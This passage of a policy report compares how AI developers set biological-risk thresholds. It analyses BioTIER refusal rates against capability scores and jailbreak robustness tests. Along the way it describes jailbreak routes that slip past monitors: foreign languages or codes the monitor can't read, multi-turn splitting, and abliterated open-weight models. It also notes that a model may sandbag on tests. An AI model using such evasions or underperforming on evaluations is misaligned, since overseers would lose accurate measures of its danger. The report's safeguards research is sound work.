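Only the radiological plans met this standard. In biology, experts rated the instruction in 19% of the model-assisted plans as at least expert-level, above the study's separate 10% mark for that measure. But the technical experts gave these plans an average 7% chance of delivering the weapon, below the study's 26% mark. That mark was based on 89 known biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 23 of which had led to its use. The company added training and filters for the radiological domain, retested the model and found it below the thresholds.

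Fixing the numbers in advance makes it harder for a developer to adjust its standard after seeing the results. But the choice of numbers still affects the verdict, and two precise, defensible rules can classify the same model differently. Suppose a model raised the average chance of delivery from 3% to 7%. That more than doubles the chance, so the model would exceed a twofold limit like the one Anterola and colleagues mention. But the increase is only four percentage points, well short of the ten that Gupta and colleagues require.

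For the biological plans, the study excluded anyone who had completed a degree in biology or a related field. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons includes people with undergraduate science degrees, so a finding of no material uplift in this study wouldn't show that a model is below that threshold. The study also had no group that revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from having more time. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well partly guards against this.

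### Three models under each other's rules

Developers reached different conclusions about three leading models from late 2025. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in August although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, under the stronger protections it had introduced for Claude Opus 4. That same month, Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift.

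Anterola and colleagues report VCT scores of about 41% for GPT-5 and about 38% for Claude Opus 4.5, which help to show how each model would fare under the other company's rules. Claude Opus 4 scored 35%.

| Model | Under Anthropic's threshold for known weapons | Under OpenAI's "High" threshold | Under Google's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Probably over, as a precaution | Over, as a precaution (actual) | Unknown |
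| Claude Opus 4.5 | Over, as a precaution (actual) | Probably over, as a precaution | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unknown | Unknown | Below (actual) |

GPT-5 would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold because it scored higher on VCT than Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic decided it couldn't rule out the danger. OpenAI would probably have treated Claude Opus 4.5 the same way as GPT-5 because their scores were close. Both inferences are based on one test. OpenAI placed GPT-4o, which scored about 30%, below "High", so the scores on either side of that threshold aren't far apart.

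It is harder to say how GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 would fare under Google's rules. Google's threshold depends on additional expected harm in particular scenarios, and a virology score doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack or how many deaths would result.

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI and Anthropic might have struggled to rule out the danger from it. This is the best available evidence, but it is weak because the index measures only general ability.

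Google's baseline, a world without generative AI, is unlikely to explain its more reassuring verdict. It is close to OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, and a modern model's uplift would look large against either. The remaining explanations are that Google's threshold requires more harm or stronger evidence, which would be a difference between the companies' rules, or that Gemini 3 Pro is worse at biology than its general score suggests, which would be a difference in capability.

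If a model like GPT-5 were released today, Reflection could rate it "Limited" even if OpenAI still rated it "High", because Reflection compares it with existing open-weight models and OpenAI with the tools of 2021. The best open-weight model in Reflection's comparison scored 56.4% on the text questions in VCT. GPT-5 was tested on a different set of questions, but if the scores are roughly comparable, a similar model would add little to what open-weight models already provide.

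### Precaution and honest disagreement

OpenAI and Anthropic treated these models as over their thresholds because they couldn't show that the models were under. Other developers may require evidence that a model is dangerous before they do the same. Suppose two developers both set their threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success, and both have the same studies, which suggest that a model multiplies that chance by somewhere between 1.2 and 2.5. A developer that acts unless it can rule out the danger would treat the model as over the threshold, while one that acts only once someone has demonstrated the danger would treat it as under.

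Evidence on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold is often unclear. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials with experts, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores for written protocols by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of a preset limit of 2. The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful than Claude Opus 4.5. These differences may be due to chance, because the samples were small and the results had no reported confidence intervals. A model may also perform below its ability if it recognises a test. Gupta and colleagues list a figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 from an Anthropic trial with eight to ten people in each group. This figure and the 1.82 probably come from different trials, but they fall on opposite sides of a limit of 2.

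Defenders of a developer that reached a less strict verdict can therefore reply that honest experts disagree about uplift, and that precautionary designations may overstate it. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its threshold for known weapons. An early RAND study found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model, and Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift in biology. If these findings reflect the real risk, Google's verdict on Gemini 3 Pro could be more accurate than OpenAI's on GPT-5.

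A later case in cyber shows that a precautionary judgment can also turn out to be correct. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" in cyber, the highest level on OpenAI's scale. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model did meet that threshold. However, cyber abilities are much easier to test than biological ones, so this case doesn't show that the biological designations were correct.

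Honest disagreement is a more convincing explanation when a developer publishes its evidence, because outsiders can then see whether it ran serious tests and interpreted them reasonably. Gupta and colleagues cite a review in which no model report met a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Without that information, outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer carefully judged uplift to be small or reached that conclusion because it was convenient.

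### When competitors affect the safeguards

Some policies let a developer take its rivals' behaviour into account. A 2025 news report, *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, linked OpenAI's clause to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. Under the conditions given above, the clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards but not its capability threshold. If OpenAI used it, a model could still be rated "High" but have weaker protections, and OpenAI would have to announce the change. The clause may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

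Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic will keep at least its existing stronger protections, including filters, access controls and security measures, for models that exceed its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. It doesn't promise to meet the more demanding industry-wide recommendations if others don't, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

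Anthropic may also justify a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. If it does so when the industry's overall risk is high, Anthropic must publish how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the oversight trust must both approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

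Anthropic separately commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, which could happen because a competitor has made progress.

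Developers that include existing AI in their baseline can get a similar result without a competitor clause, because a rival's stronger unprotected release can move their own next model below the threshold. OpenAI's clause would leave a visible record of a dangerous model with relaxed safeguards, while a moving baseline would leave a public record of only a low-risk model. The baseline itself doesn't require the developer to announce that a competitor's release changed the result, or to remain more protective than that competitor.

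### Why a developer's verdict can't measure capability

Anthropic says its policy was originally meant as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company adds stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a given level of capability. When developers follow such rules, their safeguards will match their judgments of how capable their models are. That match shows that they followed their rules, but it can't show that the models with weaker safeguards are less capable.

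Suppose that four developers have equally capable models, each scoring 60 on an ideal test. Two set their thresholds at 50, report that their models exceed them, and add strong safeguards. The other two set theirs at 70, report that their models fall below them, and add only light safeguards. Capability explains none of the difference in safeguards, because the models are equally capable, but an analyst who treated the reported threshold results as a measure of capability would conclude that it explains all of the difference.

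A developer's incentives can also influence its risk assessment. A developer that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards could raise its threshold, choose a baseline that includes more AI or require more evidence before it acts. Its low-risk verdict would then look like support for the proportionality argument, even though it resulted from weak incentives. This can happen without bad faith, because a developer may find the interpretation that requires fewer safeguards more persuasive when the evidence is unclear.

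A threshold based on the share of dangerous requests that a model answers would make the problem worse. A developer could get below it by training the model to refuse more often, without changing what the model can do. The result would then measure the safeguards, so comparing it with their strength would be circular.

Developers' verdicts are still useful for checking whether they keep their own promises. If a developer reports that a model is over its threshold and then adds no safeguards, the developer can't blame low capability. To explain differences between developers, an analyst needs capability scores from a shared test in the dangerous domain, with refusals removed, and should record each developer's verdict separately. When two models have similar scores but their developers reach different verdicts, the developers more likely differ in their thresholds or standards of evidence,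 and the analyst shouldn't attribute the resulting gap in safeguards to capability.

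## How much of the spread capability explains

Differences in general capability explain about a third of the variation in how often AI models refuse dangerous biology questions. Among the models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI released in 2026, they explain almost none of the variation. Both estimates are this report's own calculations from BioTIER's refusal data and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not published results.

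BioTIER is the only test that covers enough models from enough developers to compare with capability scores. However, it covers only plain questions in a single domain, and robustness matters more for the proportionality argument. The capability scores come from the September 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which Epoch AI re-estimated every model, so they can differ by a point or two from those given earlier. The index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It measures general ability rather than ability in biology, which weakens every comparison below.

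### Models from the same developer

If developers match safeguards to how dangerous a model is, each should put stricter safeguards on its more capable models. Anthropic appears to do this. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.1% of BioTIER's dangerous questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%, while eight other Opus and Sonnet models each refused more than 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute the gap to Anthropic's stricter protections, which it reserves for its most capable models.

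The index scores complicate the capability explanation, because three models with almost the same general capability refused very different shares of the questions. Claude Opus 4, the first model to get the stricter protections, scores 143.0 and refused about 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores 143.0 but refused about 41%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scores 142.3 and refused about 28%.

Anthropic may still have had a good reason to treat them differently. It based its decision about Claude Opus 4 mainly on biology, where the three models may differ more than they do in general capability. The index is also imprecise for differences this small. An older edition, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put Claude Haiku 4.5 at 140.5, about 2.6 points below Claude Opus 4. Alternatively, Anthropic may protect its flagships best because they get the most attention. Anthropic's models fit the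 proportionality argument if the company judged their danger correctly, but general capability alone doesn't explain the difference in safeguards.

OpenAI's GPT-5 family fits less well. The full GPT-5 refused 73.4% of the questions, more than either smaller version, as expected. But GPT-5 nano, the smallest (141.1 on the index), refused 59.6%, while the more capable GPT-5 mini (145.9) refused 46.9%.

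BioTIER's grading may account for part of that reversal. A vague or generic answer counts as a refusal, so a weak model that tries to help and fails can look well protected. This would raise GPT-5 nano's measured refusal rate more than GPT-5 mini's. It would also make weak models look safer than their developers intended, which would partly hide the relationship that the proportionality argument predicts.

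However, poor answers can't explain a difference between two equally able models. OpenAI's o4-mini scores 146.4 on the index, half a point above GPT-5 mini, and refused 72.4% of the questions. OpenAI released the two models four months apart. Refusal rates didn't rise with capability in OpenAI's later flagships either. GPT-5.5 scores almost nine points above GPT-5 on the index but refused 67.2% of the questions, about six percentage points less than GPT-5.

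### Models of similar capability

Marshall and colleagues tested one leading model from each of four developers in May 2026 and again on 2 July.

| Model | Epoch index (90% interval) | Refused in May | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 45.5% | 73.5% |
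| Grok 4.20 | 152.1 (149.3–154.1) | 80.2% | 68.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on Epoch's capability index and within a point of each other on the index from Artificial Analysis (2026). Yet Claude Opus 4.8 refused a larger share of the questions than GPT-5.5 did, by 28 percentage points in May and 43 in July.

The other two models are somewhat weaker. Grok 4.20 is 6.6 points below GPT-5.5, and the two models' intervals don't overlap. At the frontier's recent pace, that gap is between five and six months of progress. But refusals don't follow capability within the group. Grok 4.20, the least capable of the four, refused more than GPT-5.5, the most capable, in both months. By July GPT-5.5 refused the fewest questions of all.

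Other pairs of models are more closely matched. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. They score 155.0 and 154.6 on the index, both are hosted, and Marshall and colleagues first tested them eight days apart. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 94.1% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5%, a gap of almost 49 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.20, which came out on the same day and are less than a tenth of a point apart on the index, refused 96.4% and 80.2%.

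Capability can explain the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only if Google's model is much worse at biology than its general score suggests. Google did conclude that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear uplift, although it applied some mitigations as a precaution. Testing both models on virology with their refusals removed would help show whether they differ in biology.

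The pattern of refusals suggests that developers broadly agree about which questions are more dangerous but set different thresholds for refusing them. Marshall and colleagues found that a cautious model generally refuses nearly everything a permissive model refuses, and other questions too. xAI's Grok models are a partial exception because their refusals are more distinctive.

Anthropic's models also refuse more conceptual questions, while recent models from OpenAI and Google focus their refusals more on practical ones. Some of Anthropic's lead therefore comes from treating more questions as too dangerous to answer. If answers to those extra questions are less useful to an attacker, the differences in refusal rates overstate the differences in protection.

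### The same model weeks later

Between the May and July tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate rose by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's fell by 15 and Grok 4.20's by 12. Claude Opus 4.8's barely changed. The tests used the same prompts and grading and were less than eight weeks apart.

A change in capability is an unlikely cause. All four models answered almost the same share of harmless questions as before, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's additional refusals came from safeguards outside the model. SecureBio says that developers keep modifying such safeguards and that scores can change from day to day.

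Google's change covered almost a third of the gap between the most permissive and the strictest of the 52 models in BioTIER. A developer can therefore move a hosted model far up the ranking in weeks, and Google's low score in May 2026 didn't mean that it was unable to do better. The fall in GPT-5.5's score is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have loosened a filter that blocked too many scientists or weakened its protection by accident.

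These shifts also limit what any single comparison can prove. In May, Grok 4.20 refused 35 percentage points more of the questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in July it refused 5.5 points fewer. An analyst using only one month's results would therefore have ranked Google and xAI differently depending on the month.

### Whether robustness follows capability

The UK AI Security Institute tested whether more capable models resist attacks better. It took attacks from a public competition it had run with the security company Gray Swan AI and calculated how often they succeeded against each model across a range of harmful requests. It then compared these success rates with the models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

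In a straight-line fit, capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Xander Davies, who works on jailbreaks at the institute, presented the same data in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). He described a slight tendency for more capable models to resist jailbreaks better, far too small to account for the 40-fold difference in expert time described earlier.

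The institute attributes the spread to companies' effort and resources rather than to capability, and Davies cites separate classifiers and extra training as examples of what they have paid for. He says the latest models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. The institute works with developers on their defences, so it is well placed to judge, but it doesn't report what any company spent.

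Greater capability can make a model easier to attack. The institute gives the example of an attacker who talks to a model in a language or code that the model understands but the weaker system monitoring it does not.

These results are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make a model robust, but much weaker evidence about whether companies choose to protect their more dangerous models better. The attacks covered many kinds of harmful request, whereas developers often concentrate their defences on biology. A company that defended its most capable model very well against biological misuse, and hardly at all against anything else, would add little to the correlation.

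A straight line can also miss a threshold policy, under which safeguards jump once, at the threshold, and then stay level. For Anthropic's ten models in BioTIER, a straight line based on index scores explains 39% of the variation in refusals, while a single step between the two models with low refusal rates and the eight with high ones explains 98%.

The step fits so well partly because it follows Anthropic's decision about which models to protect. The fit doesn't show whether that decision was right, but it does mean that some developers could be responding strongly to danger even if R² across many developers is low, especially if each sets its threshold at a different level.

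FAR.AI's robustness tests seem at first to favour the proportionality argument. Besides the four flagships FAR.AI tested in July 2026, Timm and colleagues attacked the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak for either. They found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four models that withstood the attacks all score higher on Epoch's capability index (157.7 to 162.5) than Grok 4.5 (153.9) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6).

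However, all the models whose safeguards held come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the two whose safeguards broke come from xAI and Google. Capability and company separate the models equally well, so the results can't show which matters. Attacking Claude Opus 4.6 would help distinguish the two explanations, because it has about the same index score as Gemini 3.1 Pro. If its safeguards also broke easily, capability would look more important.

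The gap in capability is also small compared with the gap in robustness. Claude Opus 4.8 is only three to four points ahead of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about three months of progress at the frontier. An attacker needed a few hundred dollars at most to find a jailbreak for either of the weaker models, while FAR.AI found none for Claude Opus 4.8 with the same attacks. Proportionality could justify such a large difference in robustness only if a danger threshold lay within those three or four points.

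Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests, so the gap between their refusal rates probably exaggerates the difference between the two companies' protections.

### Estimating the share

The simplest estimate compares two ranges. Refusal rates across all 52 models run from 5.6% to 96.4%:

96.4 − 5.6 = 90.8 percentage points

If capability explained all of this, models of similar capability would have similar refusal rates. Among the four leading models in the table above, the range was instead

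94.9 − 45.5 = 49.4 points in May

95.0 − 52.3 = 42.7 points in July

These are 54% and 47% of the full range. On this calculation, capability could explain at most about half of the spread.

Half is a generous upper limit on how much of the spread capability explains. A range depends only on the models with the highest and lowest refusal rates, and a small group tends to have a smaller range than a large one, whatever the reason for the differences. Four models picked at random from 52 spaced evenly over the full range would cover about 62% of it on average. The four leading models cover a little less than that, so their similar capability doesn't seem to have brought their refusal rates much closer together.

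A better estimate uses all the models with scores on both scales, of which there are 48. Marshall and colleagues report average refusal rates for only some of them, but the rest can be worked out from another of their results. For each model, they list how many questions it answered on one theme, and what share of all its answered dangerous questions these made up. GPT-5 nano, for example, answered ten questions on the theme, which were 5.65% of its total:

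10 ÷ 0.0565 ≈ 177 questions answered, so 221 of 398 refused, or 56%

This method counts a question as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten attempts. Most of the resulting shares are slightly lower than the published averages. GPT-5 nano's published average is 59.6%. The table lists each model's index score, followed by its share of questions refused.

| Developer | Models |
|---|---|
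| Anthropic | Sonnet 4 (142.3, 24%); Haiku 4.5 (143.0, 38%); Opus 4 (143.0, 90%); Opus 4.1 (144.4, 90%); Sonnet 4.5 (146.9, 90%); Opus 4.5 (150.0, 91%); Sonnet 4.6 (152.2, 96%); Opus 4.6 (155.0, 94%); Opus 4.7 (155.9, 95%); Opus 4.8 (157.7, 94%) |
| OpenAI, before GPT-5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (114.3, 11%); GPT-4 (121.9, 23%); GPT-4o mini (126.9, 14%); GPT-4 Turbo (127.6, 18%); GPT-4o (129.4, 22%); GPT-4.1 nano (130.9, 18%); GPT-4.1 mini (135.8, 10%); GPT-4.1 (137.5, 16%); o3-mini (141.5, 33%); o1 (142.7, 65%); o4-mini (146.4, 70%); o3 (147.1, 70%); o3-pro (147.5, 75%) |
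| OpenAI, GPT-5 and later | GPT-5 nano (141.1, 56%); GPT-5 mini (145.9, 44%); GPT-5.1 (149.6, 64%); GPT-5 (150.0, 72%); GPT-5.2 (153.3, 65%); GPT-5.4 (156.5, 69%); GPT-5.5 (158.7, 66%); GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7, 64%) |
| OpenAI, open-weight | GPT-oss 20B (136.8, 32%); GPT-oss 120B (140.7, 41%) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Flash (140.5, 8%); Gemini 2.5 Pro (145.8, 11%); Gemini 3 Flash (151.7, 50%); Gemini 3.5 Flash (154.4, 42%); Gemini 3.1 Pro (154.6, 43%) |
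| xAI | Grok 4.20 (152.1, 78%) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Thinking (144.8, 15%); Qwen3.5 397B (147.2, 27%); Qwen3.7 Max (153.6, 25%) |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (148.2, 14%); Kimi K2.6 (151.0, 19%) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (152.0, 29%) |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (149.2, 19%) |
| Mistral | Medium 3.5 (142.5, 10%) |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B (127.4, 11%) |

The best straight line through these points is

share refused ≈ 46.7% + 1.67 × (index − 145)

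Each extra point of capability goes with a refusal rate about 1.7 percentage points higher. The fitted line explains 32% of the variation in refusal rates, and its typical error is about 25 percentage points. For example, it predicts 68% for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 94%, and 58% for GLM-5.2, which refused 29%.

The 32% estimate is uncertain. If the 48 models were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 12% to 54%. They aren't independent, because developers reuse methods across models, so the true uncertainty is greater. A few older models have several versions with different index scores, but choosing other versions changes the estimate by only about one percentage point.

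The answer also depends heavily on which models the calculation includes.

| Models included | Number | Variation explained by capability |
|---|---|---|
| All with both scores | 48 | 32% |
| Index of at least 140 | 38 | 13% |
| Index of at least 150 | 16 | 8% |
| All except open-weight models | 38 | 46% |
| Open-weight models only | 10 | Under 1% |
| Released in 2026 | 17 | 42% |
| Released in 2026 by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or xAI | 10 | 2% |

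Capability explains less of the spread among the stronger models partly because they differ less in capability. The 16 models with an index of at least 150 span only 12 points, while other influences on refusals are as large among them as among all 48 models. The line through these 16 is no flatter than the line through all 48, though its slope is very uncertain with so few models. Old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo account for much of the overall relationship. Few people would dispute that developers protect a 2026 flagship more heavily than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the rows for recent, capable models are more relevant to the dispute about uneven safeguards.

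Across all 48 models, the company that made a model explains more of the variation in refusals than capability does. Company alone explains 51%, and the two together explain 80%. The 51% is somewhat inflated, because assigning the models to the ten companies at random would still explain about 19%. Five of the companies also have only one model each, and the calculation fits those models perfectly. Among the three companies with at least five models (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), capability alone explains 47%, company alone 37%, and the two together 74%.

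Over several generations of models, then, capability and company are roughly similar in importance. But among the ten models in the last row of the table, company explains more than 99% of the variation and capability 2%. Anthropic's four models refused between 94% and 96% of the questions, OpenAI's three between 64% and 69%, and Google's two 42% and 43%. Adjusting three of the ten for the changes that Marshall and colleagues measured in July lowers the share explained by company to about 83%, but capability still explains only about 4%.

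The incentive explanation predicts persistent differences of this kind between companies with equally capable models. But companies also differ in their views on dual-use research, their standards of evidence and their engineering skill. The calculation is evidence against general capability as the main cause of the differences between current leading models, but it doesn't show which of the other causes matters most.

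Repeating the calculation with another refusal test might also show a different relationship with capability. For example, Weidener and colleagues' benchmark gave very different results from BioTIER's for Kimi K2.6.

### Open weights, thresholds and release dates

Open-weight models weaken the relationship between capability and refusals the most. The ten in the calculation have almost the same average index score as the other 38 models (145.1 against 144.7), but they refused an average of 23% of the questions, compared with 52% for the others. Leaving them out raises the share of the spread that capability explains from 32% to 46%.

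Whether to leave out the open-weight models depends on why they refuse less. Users can easily remove the refusals, so a developer could reasonably put less effort into them. If that is the reason, low refusal rates reflect a technical limit, and the 46% estimate, which excludes these models, is fairer. But the developer chose to publish the weights. If that choice is part of how carefully a company guards against misuse, the open-weight models belong in the calculation.

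Capability seems to explain 42% of the variation among the 17 models released in 2026, which would be strong support for the proportionality argument. But seven of the 17 are either open-weight models from Chinese developers or Mistral's Medium 3.5, which Marshall and colleagues don't class as open-weight. All seven have low refusal rates, and six of them are among the seven least capable models. Without these seven, capability explains 2% of the variation, so its apparent effect comes from comparing their developers with the others.

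Two open-weight models show how the choice of threshold affects the interpretation. GPT-oss 120B refused 47.1% of BioTIER's dangerous questions on average, while GLM-5.2 refused 33.4%, although it scores 11.3 points higher on the index. The proportionality argument predicts the opposite if the models are judged by what they can do.

The difference in safeguards between GPT-oss 120B and GLM-5.2 fits the capability explanation if capability is measured by distance from the frontier. When OpenAI released GPT-oss 120B in August 2025, it was 6.8 points behind the best model then available, o3-pro. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it was 10.5 points behind Claude Fable 5. A developer that sets its safeguards by relative position could defend Z.ai's lighter approach, while one with a fixed threshold would expect GLM-5.2 to have the stronger safeguards because it was the more capable model.

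A further problem is that refusal rates and capability have both risen over time. Marshall and colleagues report that Google's refusal rates rose from about 9–12% for the Gemini 2.5 models to about 45–54% for the Gemini 3 series, and OpenAI's from about 11–26% for the GPT-4 series to about 47–73% for the GPT-5 series. The newer models were more capable, but their developers also had better safeguards and faced more outside pressure, such as the European Union's obligations for general-purpose AI models, which came into force in August 2025. An estimate of capability's effect based on comparisons across generations would therefore include the effects of these other changes.

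Comparing older and newer models of similar capability helps separate the effect of capability from that of release date. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-oss 20B that August. GPT-oss 20B is slightly less capable, and its refusals are easier to remove, yet it refused 32% of the questions, while GPT-4.1 refused only 16%. Greater capability can't explain that difference. OpenAI may have changed its approach to training in those four months, or it may have trained GPT-oss 20B more cautiously because it couldn't withdraw the weights later.

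## Judging whether lighter safeguards are proportionate

General capability explains little of the difference between leading models' safeguards, but we can't tell from this whether a particular developer acted reasonably. Light safeguards chosen for a bad reason can still add nothing to the risk, and even a more careful company can underestimate the danger. To judge one developer, we need evidence about its own model, the available alternatives and the drawbacks of stronger safeguards.

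### Five questions

1. Is the model below a danger threshold that its developer did not write?
2. Has the developer shown that the model's marginal uplift is small, or only asserted it?
3. What would stronger safeguards cost, in money and in refused legitimate work?
4. Can the developer add protection later, or is the release irreversible?
5. Does the developer strengthen protection as its models improve?

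If a developer uses a threshold set by someone else, it can't define danger in a way that excludes its own model. METR provides one in a template policy for companies whose models are still short of the frontier. The template treats a model as hazardous if it could enable someone who isn't a technical expert to develop, acquire or use a chemical or biological weapon, or help experts develop one of the most severe kind. A developer could also use another company's threshold. The best evidence of whether a model crosses the threshold is its score on a domain test such as VCT, with refusals removed, compared with the scores of models that other developers have classified as over their own thresholds.

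To show that marginal uplift is small, a developer has to publish results for its own model and for named alternatives on the same tests. Outsiders can check what it publishes against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet each contained useful details that the others lacked. Epoch AI found that outsiders know very little about the quality of most of the tests developers run privately. A developer may therefore have good evidence for its uplift claim, but outsiders cannot verify the claim until the developer publishes that evidence or an independent evaluator confirms it.

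Cost determines how small a danger is worth removing. A stronger safeguard is worthwhile if

reduction in the yearly chance of a catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe > yearly cost of the safeguard

Suppose that a filter would cost a developer and its users $2 million a year, and that the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would do $10 billion of damage. With these invented figures, the filter is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 5,000. If it cost $100 million a year, the reduction would have to exceed 1 in 100. A cheap safeguard can therefore be justified for a model that adds very little to the risk. No uplift trial so far could rule out an effect as small as 1 in 5,000. However, attackers who are refused may switch to another model, so the filter's effect on the risk may be close to zero if an equally capable unprotected model is available.

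A developer that hosts its model can correct a mistake after release, but one that publishes the weights can't. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, a copy with its refusals removed. The model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that term. Because publishing weights can't be undone, it requires stronger evidence beforehand that lighter safeguards are proportionate.

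A company well behind the frontier can still have a good policy if it says in advance what would make it strengthen its safeguards. METR's template begins with "pre-frontier measures", which include a general capability threshold and early thresholds for particular hazards, and adds stronger measures for frontier models. If a developer has released several models, its record is better evidence than its policy.

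The answers don't add up to a score. Light safeguards need little further justification if the model is clearly below an outside threshold. For any other model, they are negligent, in the everyday rather than the legal sense, if the developer could cheaply have done more and hasn't shown that the model adds little to the risk.

### A floor for frontier models

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards avoids most of these judgments by setting the same minimum for every frontier model. Timm and colleagues define it as requiring developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack from a defined set can reliably elicit actionable help with a cyberattack or a weapon capable of mass casualties. Version 1.0 uses attacks built from 67 components. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that competitors already stop, though passing doesn't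 show that a model is secure.

The floor consists entirely of defences other developers already use. Timm and colleagues recommend filters that can read encoded text and check the whole conversation, since an attacker may spread a harmful request over several messages. They also suggest monitoring the model's hidden reasoning, where signs of compliance may appear before the answer, and training small classifiers on its internal activity. The model should also learn to put its developer's instructions above the user's. Each layer can catch some of what the others miss. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defence exists.

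The standard makes no allowance for a frontier model that is slightly behind the leader. FAR.AI doesn't say how far behind a model must be before it stops counting as frontier, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at a year behind the state of the art. By that definition, the leading open-weight models are frontier models, since most estimates put them four to seven months behind.

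The minimum safeguards could apply to models at every capability level. If the defences are cheap and public, a developer can use them without first proving that its model is dangerous, and nobody has to trust its estimate of uplift. Common safeguards would also leave attackers with fewer easy alternatives. Similarly, Marshall and colleagues propose BioTIER as a minimum baseline that would prevent "safeguard arbitrage", in which a user gathers dangerous information from whichever models will supply it.

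The argument for a filter weakens as capability falls, because a filter prevents nothing if the model couldn't have helped anyway. Timm and colleagues also cite research on a "jailbreak tax", a drop in the quality of a model's answers when it is jailbroken. Recent work suggests that this drop disappears as models become more capable, so an attacker may get poorer answers from a weak model than expected from its test scores.

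Open weights are a bigger obstacle, because filters and monitors work only while the developer hosts the model. A minimum standard for open-weight models would have to rely on testing the model with its refusals removed and on safeguards that last after release, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

### Strengthening safeguards with capability

Minimum safeguards don't determine how much more protection a more dangerous model needs. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers specify how their safeguards will strengthen as biological uplift increases within a capability tier. Suppose a developer's threshold is a doubling of a novice's chance of success. If one model multiplies that chance by 2.1 and another by 8, both exceed the threshold, and a policy with only one level of safeguards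 above it would give them the same protection.

Google DeepMind has added a tier of thresholds below the critical levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. Earlier versions required mitigations mainly for models that reached a critical level, which the company associates with severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, welcomes the new tier because it helps the company manage risks before they become severe.

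GovAI also wants developers to report on each major version of a product, since the same model may have different safeguards for different customers, as with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. Other recommendations cover shared benchmarks, standard robustness reports and a process for revising safeguards after new findings. Vetted scientists would get fuller access as models improve, and the developer would supervise them more closely if it relaxed the model's restrictions.

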